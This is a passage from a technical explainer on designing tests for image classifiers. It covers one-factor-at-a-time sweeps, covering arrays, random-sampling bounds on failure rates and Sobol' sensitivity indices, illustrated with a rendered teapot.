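Some statisticians have defended one-factor-at-a-time experiments for particular purposes. Frey and colleagues cite Daniel, who in 1973 suggested limiting them to cases where the effects are at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has no such noise, so any effect meets this condition.

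Frey and colleagues tested an *adaptive* version, in which the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result is the best so far, and otherwise reverses it before moving to the next factor. Frey and colleagues compared this method with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced designs like the eight-image test and can also serve as covering arrays. For each of the 66 outcomes, they used the published data to simulate 1,000 trials of each method at each noise level. The table gives the average improvement as a share of the distance from the average result to the best possible one.

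| Share of variation from interactions | Adaptive, no noise | Orthogonal array, no noise | Adaptive, high noise | Orthogonal array, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| 10–25% | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Over 50% | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

High noise here means noise as large as the factors' effects. The adaptive method did better whenever there was no noise, and its advantage was greatest where interactions were strong. A follow-up paper, *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements Than Orthogonal Arrays*, found that the method can exploit interactions even though it can't estimate them, and that aliasing harms the orthogonal arrays. The method tests each new change together with the changes already kept, so the experimenter benefits from a helpful combination without knowing that the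 changes interact.

The comparison is only with the smallest balanced designs, analysed by main effects alone, so it doesn't show that the adaptive method beats a resolution V design, which needs more runs. The adaptive method can also stop at a mediocre setting. In Anderson's example with two continuous factors, 18 runs of one-at-a-time search reached a result of 82, but the true maximum was about 94.

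A tester can reverse the method by keeping each change that lowers the score. On the classifier with redundant cues, the forest lowers the score from 5 to 3, so the tester keeps it. Adding the zebra stripes then lowers the score to 1. With six renders, the tester finds a failure that the ordinary sweep misses with the same number.

But finding a worse setting is different from ruling out failures. An engineer who gets 80% of the possible improvement still has a better product, but a tester who gets 80% of the way to the worst score may have missed the only failures. In the backlit forest example, neither change lowers the score by itself, so the adaptive search reverses each one in turn and finishes with six passes, as the sweep does.

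If a classifier passes all 32 images of the full design, it has no failures at those levels for that teapot. The 16-image design includes every combination of levels for any four factors, so it can miss only failures that require particular levels of all five. The eight-image design can miss failures that depend on just three factors. It never shows a white teapot lit from behind in the forest, so a classifier that failed only on that combination would pass every test.

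## Covering arrays for pairs and triples of values

A *covering array* is a set of configurations that includes every t-way combination (a choice of levels for t of the factors) at least once, where the tester chooses t, the array's strength. An array of strength 2 includes every pair of levels, and an array of strength 3 includes every triple and therefore every pair. The *t-way coverage* of a test is the share of t-way combinations that it includes. The teapot sweep includes 70 of the 160 pairs, so its pairwise coverage is 44%.

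A covering array only has to include each required combination of values. Because it doesn't have to let the tester separate one effect from another, it can include all four levels of every factor in few tests.

### Every pair in 16 renders

Pose and distance alone have 16 pairs of levels, and an image shows only one of them, so no test can cover every pair with fewer than 16 renders. Sixteen are enough, and the tester can work them out by hand:

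1. Draw a grid with the four poses down the side and the four distances along the top. Each cell is one render.
2. Write 000, 123, 231 and 312 in the top row. The three digits are the levels of light, background and texture.
3. For the second row, copy the top row but swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.
4. For the third row, copy the top row but swap 0 with 2 and 1 with 3.
5. For the fourth row, copy the top row but swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2.

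| | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pose 0** | 000 | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| **Pose 1** | 111 | 032 | 320 | 203 |
| **Pose 2** | 222 | 301 | 013 | 130 |
| **Pose 3** | 333 | 210 | 102 | 021 |

The bottom left cell is configuration 30333, an upside-down teapot with zebra stripes, 1 m from the camera and lit from behind in the forest. The last two digits of each cell encode background and texture, and all 16 pairs of these values appear exactly once across the grid. The same is true of any other pair of factors, so the grid is an *orthogonal array*. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* defines this as an array in which any t columns contain every possible combination of values equally often.

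The array uses as many images as the sweep but covers all 160 pairs instead of 70. Each image contains ten triples. No two images in the array share a pair, so no two share a triple, and the array covers 160 of the 640 triples, compared with 100 for the sweep.

The 16-image covering array reveals both failures that the sweep missed. The classifier that fails on backlit teapots in the forest fails on image 30333. The classifier with redundant cues fails on nine of the 16 images (56%), the same share as in the full set of 1,024.

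The 15 passes can't rule out any of the ten pairs of levels in image 30333 as the cause of its failure, because none of those pairs appears in any other image. A single-factor sweep is the right way to find the cause, as long as it starts from the failing image. The image still fails if the tester changes only the camera position, turns only the pot upright or restores only the white glaze, but it passes if the tester restores either the light or the background. With these five extra renders, the tester can trace the failure to the combination of backlight and forest background.

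### How the size grows

With L levels per factor, an array of strength t needs at least L^t configurations. The five teapot factors allow arrays that meet this minimum at every strength:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Renders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer configurations when each factor has fewer levels. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an introductory example in which six configurations cover every pair for ten two-level factors. Those factors have 1,024 configurations in total, and a single-factor sweep would take 11 renders.

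Adding factors enlarges a covering array much less than adding levels or raising the strength. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, note that the array's size grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. They cite a tool that covers every pair of values for 20 factors with ten levels each in 180 tests, out of 10^20 possible configurations, compared with 181 tests for a single-factor sweep.

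The US standards agency NIST publishes arrays that a search program has generated. These are some of the sizes from NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, which covers strength 4 and six levels per factor:

| Factors | Full set | Array |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 1,628 |
| 10 | about 60 million | 3,713 |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10^15 | 6,015 |

These arrays are not always the smallest possible. With five factors, the tester can use every combination of levels for the first four and set the fifth so that the five level numbers sum to a multiple of six. That covers every 4-way combination in 6^4 = 1,296 configurations, 332 fewer than the published array. In most cases nobody knows the minimum, as NIST explains in its introduction to the subject. The mathematician Charles Colbourn keeps tables of the best known sizes, and Grömping (2026) works on turning them into usable arrays in *Implementing uniform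 covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*.

### Building an array with a program

Many tests don't fit a regular grid because the factors have different numbers of levels or some combinations can't occur. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Mercan and Yilmaz, 2016) describes a simple greedy method for these cases. The program takes the required combinations one at a time and adds each to the first test that can include it. If no existing test can, the program starts a new one.

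Suppose the tester wants every pair for light, background and texture, with levels 0 and 1 for each.

1. The four pairs of light and background conflict with one another, so they start four tests: 00–, 01–, 10– and 11–. The dash means that the texture is still open.
2. The four pairs of light and texture fill the open places, which gives 000, 011, 100 and 111.
3. Two of the four pairs of background and texture are already present. Background 0 with texture 1 fits nowhere, and neither does background 1 with texture 0, so each starts a new test.

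The program produces six tests, although the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 would have been enough. It would have found those four if it had placed light 1 with texture 1 before light 1 with texture 0. A greedy method's result depends on the order in which it places the combinations.

The method's main advantage is that it can check every addition against a list of rules. In the earlier example, the two rules were that the camera can't be 4 m away in the kitchen and that the pot can be upside down only in the kitchen. Four of the 16 images in the grid break a rule. Deleting them loses 35 pairs that the rules allow, including the backlit forest, which appeared only in image 30333.

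The rules leave fewer pairs to cover, 155 instead of 160, but the test needs more renders. The upside-down pot has to appear under all four lights, which takes four kitchen images, and the other three poses need one kitchen image each. The wall, street and forest each need at least four images to show every light, so the total is at least 19.

### What one hit is worth

A covering array guarantees that a combination appears, but the test that includes it may still miss the failure. If one pair of levels makes the classifier fail on 20% of teapots, one render of that pair has a 20% chance of showing the failure. With n different teapots, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^n, which first passes 95% at n = 14. Running the whole grid on 14 teapots takes 224 renders.

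The tester should reshuffle the level numbers for each teapot. Each grid then still covers every pair but covers a different quarter of the triples, so about 98% of the triples appear at least once in 14 grids. The guarantee is still much weaker for triples than for pairs, because each triple appears only three or four times on average. The tester has about a 51% chance of finding a triple that fails on 20% of teapots, compared with 96% for a pair that fails equally often.

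### How many factors a software failure needs

Someone still has to choose the strength, and software testers often justify a low one by looking at past bugs. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in the NASA reports or the earlier studies needed more than six conditions at once.

Pairs did best in the medical device study they cite, where testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults in 109 product recalls. The most complex fault needed four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. On NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system for planning spacecraft operations, testing pairs detected over 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of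 the bugs in the engine and interface.

NIST calls this pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations, but adds that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the same data "certainly not conclusive".

The medical device database contained 342 software recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions involved. Failures with many conditions are harder to reproduce and describe, so they may well be more common among the other 233. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) also reports contrary evidence from tests of train control software with deliberately inserted faults. On average, covering all pairs detected 52% of the faults, all triples 57% and all 4-way combinations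 60%. Inserted faults may differ from natural ones, and timing matters in such software, but a gain of only eight percentage points from pairs to 4-way combinations is striking.

### Why networks may differ

In ordinary software, few faults depend on many conditions. A plausible reason is that programmers rarely nest many conditions. A NASA presentation (2012) traces a fault that occurs when an altitude setting is 0 and a flow volume is below 2.2. The programmer wrote a check for the altitude and, inside that branch, a check for the volume, followed by the faulty line. That line runs whenever both conditions are true, whatever the other inputs are.

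A trained network has no such branches for the tester's factors, and small losses from everything in the image can add up. Suppose a classifier scores 5 on the baseline teapot and loses half a point for each factor changed from its baseline level, whatever the new level. With a pass mark of 3, it passes after any four changes and fails after all five. It therefore fails in 3^5 = 243 of the 1,024 configurations, or 24%.

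The grid of 16 renders misses all of them. Every configuration except 00000 has exactly one factor at the baseline, so every score is at least 3. If the tester swaps the numbers for white glaze and steel in the texture column, the grid still covers every pair, but three of the 16 images now change all five factors, and the classifier fails on them. Recording the scores would also reveal the problem, because the losses add up.

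Kuhn and colleagues' argument requires that the software not depend on complex sequences of events, and that each variable have a small set of values, or groups of values that the software treats alike. A classifier that takes single images meets the first condition, but the second is hard to meet with images because the classifier may not treat all kitchens, for example, alike.

### Searching for rare subgroups

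Some failures of image classifiers seem to need only a few factors. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) used a covering array to look for such failures. It generated images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, rather than a 3D renderer. It described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible subgroups. An array of strength 3 reduced these to 1,230, with 16 images generated for each.

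Metzen and colleagues then ranked the subgroups by the median probability that a classifier gave to a particular wrong answer. One of the strongest results was for a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 consistently recognised the minivan after any one of these changes alone, but with all of them together it labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowploughs. Metzen and colleagues suggest that orange paint and snowy forests are more typical of snowploughs, and that a rear view hides the lack of a plough. A statistical breakdown supports this, since it took at least three factors to explain most of the variation in the snowplough answers.

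Most of the images must have looked enough like minivans, even if Stable Diffusion drew some snowploughs, because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made the same mistake on only 1% of them. Metzen and colleagues also collected 16 real photographs that fitted the description, and each classifier they tried called between 6 and 8 of them snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on 6, a far higher rate than its 1% on the generated images. Sixteen photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the weakness is real and that the generated images can understate it.

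A written description also gives less control than a renderer. In a simpler test with 100 subgroups of cars, an automatic check estimated that an image showed the requested colour, background and type with an average probability of about 89%. The array guarantees that the tester asks for every triple, but the images may not show every triple. Asking only for "a car" was much worse, because some subgroups almost never appeared among 40,000 images.

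Taking the median protects the ranking from a few badly drawn images. But if a combination causes a failure on 20% of objects and leaves the rest unaffected, the median of 16 images will barely move, even though at least one of the 16 will probably fail.

### Measuring the coverage of a dataset

The same counting works for images that already exist, provided that somebody has recorded their factors. *Set-difference coverage* compares two datasets. It is the number of t-way combinations in the first that are missing from the second, divided by the number in the first:

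|T^t \ S^t| / |T^t|

Here T^t and S^t are the sets of t-way combinations in datasets T and S. If T is the 16-image grid and S is the teapot sweep, the pairwise value is 90/160, or 56%. Swapping T and S gives zero, because the grid contains every pair in the sweep. If T is the test images and S is the training images, a high value means that many combinations in the test images are absent from the training images.

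Cody and colleagues used this measure to pick out difficult images among their rotated digits. They separated images with at least one pair of values that never appeared in the upright training digits from images with only familiar pairs.

| Rotation | Images with a new pair, out of 10,000 | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
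| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

The images with new pairs were clearly harder. This may be partly because one of the four factors is the digit itself. If the network that compresses the images represents a rotated 7 in a way that doesn't resemble any upright 7, a classifier is likely to misread it. This isn't an obstacle in a simulated test, since the tester knows what the object is.

The classifier could fail even when every pair of values in an image had appeared in the training data. At 90 degrees, it got only 21% of 6,848 such images right. The measure is therefore better for choosing what to test next than for deciding that a model is safe. A tester with labelled training photographs could list the pairs of background and lighting missing from them and render those first.

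Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, used missing combinations to choose which data people should label for training. They tested this with three kinds of model on six datasets of recorded features, such as car ratings and chess positions. A method that combined missing combinations with the model's uncertainty did best in six trials. Choosing the data about which a group of three models was most uncertain on average did best in seven, so coverage was competitive but not clearly better.

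In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of combinations covered was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects. They mention recent uses of combinatorial testing on language models and other machine learning systems, but their own results are about conventional programs.

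### Compared with random renders

The simplest alternative to a covering array is to draw each level at random. Any particular pair of teapot levels appears in one out of 16 random renders on average. Sixteen random renders include that pair with probability 1 − (15/16)^16, or 64%, and the tester needs 47 to be 95% sure of including it. The grid includes it for certain. The two methods are almost equal for triples. Sixteen random renders include a particular triple with probability 22%, and the grid includes 25% of all triples.

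*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) proves that if every combination is possible, random testing becomes more effective as the number of factors grows, and approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. This is because the covering array grows with the number of factors, while the chance that a random test includes a particular combination stays the same. For a 4-way combination of six-level factors, that chance is 1 in 1,296. A set of random tests as large as the NIST array includes the combination with a probability of 72% for 5 factors, 94% for 10 and 99% for 20.

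Arcuri and Briand also point out that random testing has some minimum chance of detecting interactions of any size, even when the budget is too small for a covering array. For example, the classifier that fails only after five changes passes the grid as printed, but sixteen random renders would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

Rules about impossible combinations can reverse the comparison, and Arcuri and Briand show that random testing can then be arbitrarily worse than a covering array. With the two kitchen rules, only 12 of the 768 possible configurations show an upside-down pot lit from behind. A tester who picks configurations at random from the 768 needs 191 renders to be 95% sure of seeing this pair, instead of 47 without the rules. Stricter rules could make the pair as rare as one likes, but a covering array would still have to include it.

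Neither method uses knowledge of which combinations are likely to fail. Wan and Wang found more of the affected questions by testing the strongest changes first than by using pairwise arrays of the same size. A tester with a good guess about those likely failures should therefore render them before covering the remaining pairs.

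## Random sampling and the failure rates it can bound

When a model passes every test in a covering array, the tester knows which combinations it passed, but not how often it would fail on the rest. Random sampling can bound that failure rate. For each image, the tester makes a fresh random draw of a level for every factor and renders the resulting configuration. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) describe the same difference for ordinary software. A clean result on tests picked by a rule deserves as much confidence as the rule does, while a clean result on randomly drawn tests supports a numerical estimate of reliability for the distribution they came from.

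### No failures in n draws

Let p be the *failure rate*, the chance that the model fails on one random draw. The chance that it passes n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 10% of the time still passes 16 draws in a row with probability 0.9^16, or 19%, so 16 passes are weak evidence against a 10% failure rate. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

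1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n random draws fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 17% for 16 draws and 1% for 300. For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons for samples above 30, since a surgeon who has never seen a complication may not have done enough operations.

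The formula doesn't include the number of possible configurations, so 300 random draws without a failure give the same 1% upper limit on the failure rate for the teapot's 1,024 configurations as for the 262,144 configurations of nine four-level factors.

The formula does not apply to the 16 passes of the single-factor sweep, because the tester chose those configurations instead of drawing them at random. The classifier with redundant cues passes all 16 but fails 56% of the full set. Four random draws from that set would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure.

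The 95% means that, in repeated use, the limit would fall below the true failure rate at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the failure rate is likely to be near the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. Suppose a tester knows that an old classifier fails 0.5% of the time, and a new one passes all 300 draws. The new classifier's limit is 1%, so a tester who treats this as its failure rate will keep the old one. But a classifier that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 300 draws only 22% of the time, so the result is mild evidence that the new one is better.

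The paper's preferred method starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate that reflects what the tester already knows, then updates it with the test results. The choice of starting distribution matters a lot when there are no failures. After 300 draws without a failure, two common choices meant to express ignorance give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

### When some draws fail

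With k failures in n draws, the exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. Statistical software gives the upper limit directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Three failures in 300 draws give an observed rate of 1% and an upper limit of 2.6%. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

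GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, to test control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. They calculate how many simulated runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 5%:

| Failures seen | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding runs only while the target still looks achievable. That saves runs, but the figures in the table apply only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is just above 5%, and the tester approves the software after 45 runs if there are no failures, after 77 if there is at most one, or after 105 if there are at most two. The chance of wrongly approving the software is then about 18% instead of 10%. A tester who wants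 to check the results three times can divide the 10% among the checks, which makes each one stricter.

Choosing the best of several tested versions causes the same problem. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, states the exact limit for a single fixed plan. If a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier that each fail 5% of the time, with 59 separate draws per version, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes everything. The formula would then put that version's failure rate below 5%, although it is 5%. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new draws.

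### How rare a failure can be

If a failure occurs only when t factors each take one particular level out of four, it occurs in 1/4^t of the configurations. The table shows how many uniform random draws give a 95% chance of finding the failure at least once, and the chance that 300 draws will find it.

| Factors needed | Share of configurations | Draws for a 95% chance | Chance of a hit in 300 draws |
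|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 47 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 191 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 766 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 3,067 | 25% |

So 300 clean draws are good evidence against any particular failure that needs two or three factors, but 300 draws have a 31% chance of missing one that needs four. This is consistent with the 1% limit, because a four-factor failure occurs in only four of the 1,024 configurations and the limit allows ten.

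Random sampling is a poor choice for the last row. Because draws can repeat, finding a single bad configuration takes about three times as many renders as covering the full set. For one teapot and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, the tester should render all 1,024 configurations and use sampling only for spaces too large to render in full.

A failure is rarer, and takes more draws to detect, when each factor has more levels or when the failure affects only some objects. With ten levels per factor, a failure that requires two particular levels takes 299 draws to detect. If the backlit forest makes the classifier fail on 20% of teapots, and the tester draws a new teapot each time, the failure rate is 1 in 80 and detection takes 239 draws. That is close to the 224 renders needed to run the pairwise covering array on 14 teapots.

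### The limit belongs to one distribution

A failure rate depends on how often each configuration comes up, so an upper limit on it applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. In one test, GS and colleagues added random noise to the sensors and movements of a simulated robot that had to reach a goal safely. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, a controller trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed 47.9% of 10,000 runs (upper limit 49.1%). With uniform noise at the same nominal setting, it failed 32.2% (upper limit 33.3%). The upper limit from the uniform test is therefore far below the failure rate in the Gaussian test, probably because the same setting produces a wider spread of noise in the Gaussian case.

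Bounding the failure rate separately at several settings also leaves the settings between them untested. Another controller, TRPO-Lagrangian, had an upper limit of 3.3% with no noise and 40.0% with Gaussian sensor noise at 0.05. The experiment included no noise levels between these, so we can't tell from it how much noise this controller tolerates. Drawing the noise level at random from the whole range would bound the average failure rate over that range, but the rate could still be high in part of it.

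The failure rate of the classifier that fails on backlit forest scenes depends heavily on the distribution of images. The rows below vary only the mix of images, not which kinds of scenes the classifier gets wrong. The first four rows assume that light and background are independent.

| Images | Backlit | Forest | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random test | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Online shop | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
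| Campsite | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Holiday photographs | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Holiday photographs, backlit only in the forest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Backlight and forest each occur at the same frequency in the last two rows. A tester who matches each factor's frequency separately can therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten.

Drawing images from the expected mix gives the limit on the failure rate that matters to users, but it can take a great many draws to reach rare combinations. In the online shop, a tester would need about 15,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one backlit teapot in a forest. A tester who samples uniformly finds the weakness much sooner and can then estimate how often it would matter in the shop.

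The tester can also convert a limit from one distribution to another. If no configuration is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test. Suppose that in use each factor is at its baseline level half the time, independently of the others, and its other three levels are equally common. The baseline configuration then makes up 1/32 of the images, which is 32 times its share of a uniform test, so r is 32. A 1% limit from 300 uniform draws with no failures becomes a 32% limit, which is almost useless.

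The single-factor sweep helps here because its 16 passes cover the configurations that this user will meet most often. If this teapot has also passed the sweep, every remaining failure must have at least two factors off the baseline. The most common configuration of that kind makes up 1/288 of the images in use, about 3.6 times its share in the test, so the limit falls to 3.5%.

### Objects, seeds and independence

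The draws also have to be independent. GS and colleagues meet this condition by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run and carrying nothing over from the previous run.

The easiest mistake in an image test is to draw many configurations but few objects. Suppose a classifier fails every image of the 10% of teapots that have square handles and passes every image of the rest. A tester picks ten teapots at random and renders each in 30 random configurations. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten has a square handle and all 300 images pass. Using 300 in the formula then gives a limit of 1%, a tenth of the true failure rate. Using 10, the number of teapots, gives a valid but loose limit of 26%.

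Choosing a new teapot at random for every image avoids the problem, if the tester has enough 3D models. If the model being tested answers partly at random, each run also needs a new random seed. Testing one teapot many times is still useful, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to that teapot.

### Repairing the single-factor test

Independent draws can reveal a failure without showing which factors caused it. A single-factor sweep compares matched images, which makes the cause clear, but only ever compares them at one baseline. The tester can keep the matched images and change the baseline:

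1. Draw a random configuration and render it.
2. Change one factor, such as the light, to a different level drawn at random. Leave the others alone and render again.
3. Record whether the model's answer or score changed.
4. Return to step 1 with a new random configuration.

Suppose the tester checks the classifier that fails on backlit forest scenes, using pairs of images that differ only in light. A quarter of the pairs have the forest as background, and in half of those, one of the two images is backlit. The result therefore flips between pass and fail in 1/8 of the pairs. At that rate, 23 pairs give a 95% chance of at least one flip. For the classifier with redundant cues, changing the background flips the result in 3/8 of pairs, so seven pairs are enough for the same chance.

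*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) describes a version that needs fewer runs, the *radial design*. The tester changes each factor in turn from the same random starting point, then repeats this from a new one. For the teapot, six renders give one pair for each of the five factors. An ordinary one-factor-at-a-time test is "a radial design of size one", so a tester who already has software for a sweep can run a radial design by calling that software repeatedly with random starting points.

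With 15 starting points, or 90 renders, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing the backlit forest cause a flip. Independent draws need only 47 renders for the same chance of hitting that failure. The extra renders show which change made the difference, and they test every factor at once. The starting points are independent draws, so the tester can also use them to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

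### First-order and total effects

The results of these pairs also estimate a standard measure of how much each factor matters. Let y be the outcome and V(y) its variance over random configurations. For factor i, write xᵢ for its level and x₋ᵢ for the levels of all the others. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, give the two definitions, both known as Sobol' indices:

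- **First-order effect:** Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y). Average the outcome at each level of the factor, then take the variance of those averages as a share of the total.
- **Total effect:** Tᵢ = E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y). Hold every other factor fixed, take the variance that this factor still causes, and average over all settings of the others.

A factor's first-order effect leaves out its interactions with other factors, and its total effect includes all of them. Both definitions assume that the tester draws the factors independently of one another.

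In the backlit forest example, let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The classifier fails 1/16 of the time, so V(y) = 1/16 × 15/16 = 15/256. The average failure rate is 1/4 with the backlight and zero with the other three lights, and the variance of these four averages is 3/256. The first-order effect of light is therefore 3/15, or 0.2. With the other factors fixed, light makes a difference only in front of the forest, where it causes a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The forest is the background a quarter of the time, so the average variance is 3/64, or 12/256, and the total effect is 12/15, or 0.8. Background has the same first-order and total effects. The total effects add up to 1.6 because each includes the interaction between light and background, which accounts for 0.6 of the variance.

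First-order effects get worse at detecting failures that need more factors, whereas total effects hardly change:

| Factors needed | First-order effect of each | Total effect of each | Pairs per factor for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 382 |

In the reversal example, the classifier relies on the contrast between the pot and its background, so texture and background each have a first-order effect of zero and a total effect of 1. Total effects would probably also have revealed Sarkar's shortcut, because they include the interaction between position and shape that his one-way analysis left out.

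A total effect is a share of the variance, so it does not measure how often the model fails. Light has a total effect of about 0.8 whether the model fails in 6% of the configurations or 0.4%. Testers should report the failure rate alongside the total effect.

### Estimating them from pairs

Jansen's formula estimates the total effect directly from N matched pairs. Write y for the outcome of the first image in a pair and y′ for the second:

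T = Σ (y − y′)² / (2N × V(y))

With pass/fail results, each squared difference is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so the formula becomes half the share of pairs that flip, divided by the variance. Suppose the tester renders 200 pairs and gets 19 flips, with 25 failures among the 400 images. Half the share of flips is 0.5 × 19/200 = 0.0475. The failure rate is 25/400 = 0.0625, so the variance is 0.0625 × 0.9375 = 0.0586, and the estimate is 0.0475/0.0586 = 0.81.

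The formula assumes that the tester redraws the level without looking at the old one, so a factor with four levels keeps its level in a quarter of the pairs. The pairs in the repaired test always change the level, which makes flips more common. Multiplying the share of these pairs that flip by 3/4 corrects for this before the formula is used. For the backlit forest, 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32, and half of that divided by 15/256 gives 0.8 again.

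Puy and colleagues compared eight of the many formulas for estimating the total effect, randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs and the number of runs, and Jansen's was among the most accurate. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it partly because the estimate is never negative and is exactly zero if the true total effect is zero. In the image test, for example, a factor that never changes the output can't produce a flip, so its estimate is zero. However, a factor that produces zero flips in 23 pairs could still have a flip rate of up to 12%, by the same formula as for failures.

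First-order effects need different pairs. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes the general idea as freezing some inputs and redrawing the rest, so the tester would keep the light and redraw everything else. It notes that using four sets of inputs instead of two can improve on the classical calculation when the effect is small, for example below 0.1. The individual factors in a three-factor failure already have effects in that range.

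With few renders, a simpler measure may be enough. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes a method Morris proposed in 1991. It divides each change in the output by the size of the step that caused it, then averages these *elementary effects* for each factor. Steps between named levels such as steel and wood have no size, so the tester can use the change in score itself. Taking absolute values first keeps a change of +3 points at one background and −3 at another from averaging to zero. A large spread among the changes suggests that the factor's effect depends on other settings.

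Morris's method and Jansen's formula can use the same images. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* recommends starting with a few random baselines to find the factors that seem to matter, then adding more baselines until the estimates of the total effects are precise enough.

### Samples that spread out evenly

Independent draws leave gaps and clusters. In 16 draws, the backlight might appear seven times or not at all. *Latin hypercube sampling* prevents this. For n draws, it divides each factor's range into n equal parts, uses each part once, and matches the parts of different factors at random. For the teapot, 16 images would include each of the four lights exactly four times, and likewise each background, distance, texture and pose.

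This clearly improves estimates of averages and first-order effects, since no level is over-represented by chance. It helps less with combinations. Sixteen such images have a 73% chance of including the backlit forest, compared with 64% for 16 independent draws, and a 95% chance takes 36 such images instead of 47 independent draws.

A *low-discrepancy sequence*, such as a Sobol' sequence, uses a fixed rule to place each new point so that the whole set stays evenly spread over the space. Puy and colleagues note that this leaves smaller unexplored volumes than random sampling. They also cite a finding that random samples may give more accurate sensitivity estimates when high-order interactions are important. This matters for stress tests because failures that require several factors involve such interactions.

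The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) does not apply to Latin hypercube or Sobol' samples. It comes from multiplying the chances of passing each draw, which is correct only if the draws are independent. In a Latin hypercube, an image that uses the backlight makes the backlight less likely in the others. An ordinary Sobol' sequence is not random, so there is no probability to calculate unless the tester first scrambles it at random.

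Spreading the points out can make a clean result less or more likely. It is less likely with the backlit forest, so the formula would be cautious there, but more likely with the classifier that relies on contrast. Suppose the pot's texture and the background can each be white or dark, and this classifier fails whenever they match, which is half the time. Four independent draws all pass with probability 1/16, or 6%. A Latin hypercube of four images has two white pots and two dark backgrounds, and all four images pass if the white pots get the dark backgrounds. The chance of that is 1/6, or 17%, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

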